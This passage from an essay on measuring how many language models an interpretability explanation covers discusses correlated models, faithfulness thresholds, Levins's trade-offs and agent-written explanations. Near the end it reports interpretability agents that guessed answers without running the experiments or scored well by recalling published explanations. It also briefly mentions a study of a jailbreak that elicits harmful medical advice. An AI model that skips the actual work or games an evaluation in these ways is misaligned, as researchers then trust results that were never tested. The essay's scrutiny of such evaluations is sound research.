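Dropping the threshold and summing faithfulness, as in the last row, doesn't help. That sum equals the average of the count over every threshold from 0 to 1, and an account with a faithfulness of 0.1 on each of 100 models would beat all three with a sum of 10. Researchers could instead give credit only for faithfulness above a floor t, by adding up f(m) − t for the models that exceed it. But the ranking would then depend on the floor, since A beats C by 1.20 to 1.05 with a floor of 0.50 and loses by 0.60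 to 0.90 with a floor of 0.55. The choice of ablation could also change the ranking, because faithfulness scores depend heavily on it.

### Whether twelve models are twelve tests

A's 12 models may amount to fewer than 12 independent tests. Models in one family usually share a design and much of their training text. Developers also train models to imitate the outputs of other models, a technique called distillation, so models from different companies may be related in ways outsiders can't see.

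Statisticians often convert n correlated cases into an effective number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between cases. If ρ is 0, 12 models count as 12 independent cases, and if ρ is 1, they count as one. The relevant correlation is between an explanation passing on one model and passing on another, and nobody seems to have measured it. Studies of models' wrong answers give a rough idea of how alike models are.

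*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more correlated between models that shared a provider or a base architecture, or were similar in size. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even when they differed in these ways. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors.

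*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 models for rough estimates of quantities. The correlation between two models' errors averaged about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme values. If the models' biases had been independent, averaging their estimates would have shrunk the bias by a factor of √15, or 3.87. In one dataset the factor was 1.00, so averaging did not reduce the bias. Pairs of models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than other pairs.

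With ρ at 0.65, A's 12 models count as 1.5 independent ones and C's three count as 1.3, so A's lead almost disappears. Even if A covered many more models, they would never count as more than 1/0.65, or about 1.5. This is only an illustration, because models can make the same mistakes for reasons unrelated to their mechanisms, such as errors in the answer key. Two models can also reach the same wrong answer through different mechanisms.

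Dependence between models matters most for predictions about new ones. An account that is true of 12 closely related models in use still covers 12 models, but those successes are much weaker evidence that it will hold for a thirteenth than successes on 12 unrelated models would be.

Climate scientists have a similar problem, because they combine projections from many models on the assumption that the models are independent estimates. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) review remedies in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, including weighting models, using only some of them, and testing the combination on data not used to build it.

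Agreement can even come from a shared flaw. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, gives an example that involves equations instead of neural networks. A standard equation for the size x of a population is

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

where r is the rate of increase and K is the number the environment can support. Ecologists can derive from it that species with a high r have smaller populations on average, and a more elaborate model of predators and prey gives the same result. But in both models, a high r also makes a population crash faster when it is too large, which nobody intended when defining r. If predators remove a fixed share p of the population, it settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r. Two models had agreed on a conclusion that one extra term could reverse.

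The best available fix is to build an account on some model families and count only the others. A would score 1 if its inventors had used one of their two families to build it, and C would score 2 if its inventors had used one of their three. The studies of errors suggest that even different families are far from independent, so the held-out families should also differ in training text and architecture.

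The choice of models is also biased toward smaller ones. Shao and colleagues note that most direct searches for circuits have used models with around eight billion parameters or fewer. A high count could therefore be weak evidence that an explanation covers the largest models.

### What people would do to raise the count

An easy way to cover more models is to describe them more vaguely. Requiring a minimum faithfulness score helps if every explanation has to predict the same ablations, but A shows that a fixed minimum can be hard to interpret. A score of 0.60 could be close to the best any circuit of that size can do in those models, or far below it.

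Researchers can find out by searching each model afresh and comparing:

R = (f_account − f_random) / (f_fresh − f_random)

Suppose random circuits score 0.25 and A scores 0.60. If a fresh search finds circuits that score 0.65, A has kept 88% of the available advantage over random circuits. If the fresh circuits score 0.95, A has kept only 50%. This measure works only if the fresh circuit is good, and many of those that Shao and colleagues' predicted circuits beat were not. Using the best circuit from several searches would reduce this problem.

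People could also raise the count by studying mechanisms that almost any language model would learn. To find mechanisms that generalize, Trott recommends choosing functions closely tied to tokens and next-token prediction, rather than functions defined by abstract human concepts. He expected heads that attend to the previous token to appear in many models, including small ones, because they are simple and very useful. This is a sensible way to begin studying generalization, but a breadth score would draw effort towards such mechanisms and away from deception or refusal, which are harder to define and matter more to an auditor.

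Requiring each account to recover a minimum share of a complete behaviour would help, because a previous-token head takes part in many behaviours but explains little of any of them alone. Researchers could also settle the list of behaviours before anyone looks for mechanisms, so that nobody gets credit for picking an easy behaviour.

A count of successes also leaves out failures. If an account has a 10% chance of passing on any given model by luck, someone who tried it on 120 models would expect 12 passes, the same as A's count. Readers who saw only the successes could not tell the two results apart. Researchers should therefore list the models before testing and report every result.

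Researchers should also state how likely an account is to pass on each new model before they test it. Suppose an account passes on five new models from one family and fails on five from another. One researcher had given it a 90% chance on all ten. A second had given it 90% on the first family and 10% on the other. Forecasters often score such predictions by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. The first researcher scores 0.41 and the second 0.01, although the account has a breadth of five in both cases. Unlike a count of models, this score gives researchers credit for knowing where an account stops working.

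### A dangerous trait in one model

Some of the most important findings could never score more than one. If a company fine-tunes a model and accidentally gives it a dangerous behaviour, a perfect explanation of that behaviour covers only one model. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of a jailbreak that gets Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give harmful medical advice. They found groups of neurons responsible for the behaviour and could change it by strengthening or weakening those neurons. A count of models would give this finding the same score as an explanation of how that one model chooses between two names.

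The repairs described so far don't solve this problem. Holding out model families makes it worse, because a trait from one company's fine-tuning will usually be absent from other families. Levins saw a similar limitation in general theories of populations, which he wrote leave out factors with small effects and factors "which have large effects but only in rare cases".

Broad accounts could still be useful in such a case. Shao and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning often strengthens existing mechanisms instead of creating new ones, so someone who knows how models in a family usually produce medical advice may know where to look for the fault. But the broad account would not show that this model has the fault, or what triggers it.

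One could weight each model by how many people use it and each behaviour by how much harm it could do, but someone would have to estimate the harm before anyone understood the behaviour. A separate score for each model would be simpler. Before a release, for example, a company could report how many of a fixed list of dangerous behaviours it can explain faithfully in that model. Breadth does not measure this, and there is no obvious reason to combine the two scores into one number.

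### Whether breadth and fit have to conflict

A lost all 12 of its models when the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.8. Biologists have long argued about whether such losses are unavoidable. In 1966 Levins claimed that nobody can maximize a model's generality, realism and precision at once. A complete description of an ecosystem might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, and the solution would mean nothing to a human reader. Biologists therefore give up one of the three. The last column of this table adds rough counterparts in interpretability.

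| Given up | Example from Levins | Counterpart in interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | a fishery model fitted to one situation | a detailed circuit for one network |
| Realism | predator–prey equations that ignore time lags | an exact formula that ignores a network's untidy neurons |
| Precision | predictions that one quantity will be greater than another | "find the repeated name and suppress it" |

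Levins preferred to give up precision. He recommended studying a problem with several models that make different simplifications, and trusting the conclusions they share. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies," he wrote. This works only if the simplifications are independent, as the example of the fast-breeding species shows.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticized the argument in 1993. They defined one model as more general than another if it applies to more real systems, which is close to a count of models covered. They also denied that the trade-off is necessary, describing changes that improve a model in all three respects.

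In *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993), Levins replied that he had never said a model's generality, realism and precision could not increase together. A poor model can improve in all three. As it gets better, there are fewer ways to improve them all at once, and eventually any gain in one means a loss in another. He argued that anyone who believes a single model can be best in every respect has to show it. *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* (2022) also defends him, arguing that his claim was about the practice of building models and not only about their formal properties.

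Levins also objected to the definition of generality, because whether a model applies to a system depends on which properties of the system someone wants to understand. The equation dN/dt = rN describes most populations badly, since it lets them grow forever, but bacteriologists use it successfully for the phase in which bacteria multiply freely. Similarly, an account of name selection might apply to 12 models if someone wants to know which name the models output, but to only three if they want to know what happens after an ablation.

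Levins's reply is convincing, and it implies that breadth and fit often conflict, but not always. Wu and colleagues' combined account of group operations described the neurons better and still applied to more than one network. McCracken and colleagues, however, covered both the Clock and the Pizza with one explanation only by leaving out how each combines its inputs.

Researchers can also avoid much of the conflict between breadth and fit by leaving some values in an explanation to be measured in each model. For example, "the network adds angles at a few frequencies" covers many networks that do modular addition, and measuring the frequencies in one of them turns it into a precise account of that network. Gross and colleagues' proofs for small transformers also combine a general part with measurements of each model. Someone still has to make these measurements for every model, so the value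 of this approach depends on how much work they take.

### The price of explaining one more model

Parts of the work now take very little effort. One common method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features or neurons influenced a model's answer to a prompt. A researcher then sorts the features into labelled groups, such as "Texas" in a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Sorting them entirely by hand can take one to two hours per graph.

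In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave the job to GPT-5 mini. This cost 3 to 6 cents for a graph with about 80 features and 61 cents for one with about 585. On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the model found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, 97 times. It missed the group twice, and in the remaining case the graph contained no such features. Suppressing these groups made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

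In arithmetic, though, the labels were too coarse to capture known structure. Patel and colleagues studied only one model, Gemma-2 2B, using transcoders that others had trained for it. Each graph also explains only one prompt. The researchers annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia passages, had another language model pick ten for them to review, and found two of those interesting.

Arora and colleagues automated more of the process, though a person still chose the number of groups. They scored each label by how well a language model could use it to predict what activates a group and how the group affects the output. Automatic labels averaged 0.77 for predicting activation, compared with 0.78 for human labels, and 0.81 for predicting effects on the output, compared with 0.65. The method generates several descriptions and keeps the ones that score best, which may explain some of the automatic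 labels' lead in predicting effects.

AI agents can also run experiments. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, an agent received an already located circuit, proposed what each part did, and tested its guesses by intervening on the model. The researchers tried the agent on 84 small artificial transformers with known circuits, then on a ten-part circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3 8B.

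| Model running the agent | Cost per small circuit | Small circuits whose task it described correctly | Parts of the Llama circuit described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $1.76 | 75% | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.92 | 63% | 6 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.40 | 83% | 1 of 10 |

Gemini did best on the small circuits and worst on the real one, where it often mistook signals that correlate with the answer for its causes. A good result on artificial circuits is therefore weak evidence that an agent can explain a real model. Even on the small circuits, the best agent sorted only 79% of the parts correctly into five broad categories. If each label independently had a 79% chance of being right, a ten-part circuit would be labeled entirely correctly about 9% of the time.

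Agents can also reach the right answer without doing the experiment. On a subset of 31 circuits, Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, identified the task as often as the specialized agent, but it intervened on the model in only 15. In four cases it didn't load the model and guessed from example inputs and outputs.

An agent can also score misleadingly well by remembering published explanations. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 whose explanations of six circuits seemed competitive with human experts' when compared with published ones. But when they asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without any data, it listed the heads by number and described their functions. The agent did not rely on memory alone, since its explanations became much worse when the researchers scrambled most of the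 experimental results.

The published explanations were not always reliable either. One head in Pythia-160M had the label "previous-token head", but in a test on 150 ordinary passages it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that disagreed with the label would have lost marks.

### What cheap explanations change

The argument that broad explanations save work gets weaker as that work gets cheaper. If explaining a model from scratch takes c work and checking an existing explanation on it takes v, an explanation that covers n models saves (n − 1)(c − v). With invented figures of 100 hours and 10 hours, covering 12 models saves 990 hours. If an agent can do the same tasks for $2 and $1, it saves $11. Both tasks include testing the explanation, which is the step where agents are least reliable, so c and v may end up close together.

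We have not reached that point for whole circuits. The agents' prices don't include the cost of finding the circuit, and a human still has to catch the mistakes. But the error rates come from models available in the first half of 2026 and will probably fall.

Breadth is also easier to measure when explanations take little work to produce. Comparing A with a new circuit found separately in each of 12 models would once have taken 12 research projects, which is one reason so few people have made such comparisons. Agents could make them routine and report the failures along with the successes.

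But if one agent explains all 12 models, its habits are another reason the explanations aren't independent. An agent that remembers the circuit in GPT-2 small might describe Name Movers in every model, and the count would go up because of what it had read. Researchers could shuffle the heads within each layer to make a memorized list of heads useless. The agent could still guess the usual roles, so its account should also have to predict the results of unpublished ablations.

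Other parts of the case for breadth don't depend on cost. Outsiders can't run an agent on a model whose weights are secret, however little it charges. Knowledge of other models also helps people judge a cheap explanation. Suppose 95% of the models in a family have backup heads, and an agent that looks for them is wrong 20% of the time. If it reports that a new model has none, the chance that it is right is

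(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.17

Someone who knew nothing about the family and started from even odds would put the chance at 80%. An auditor who knows the family has good reason to repeat the ablations before believing the report, but about one such report in six would come from a model that really is different.
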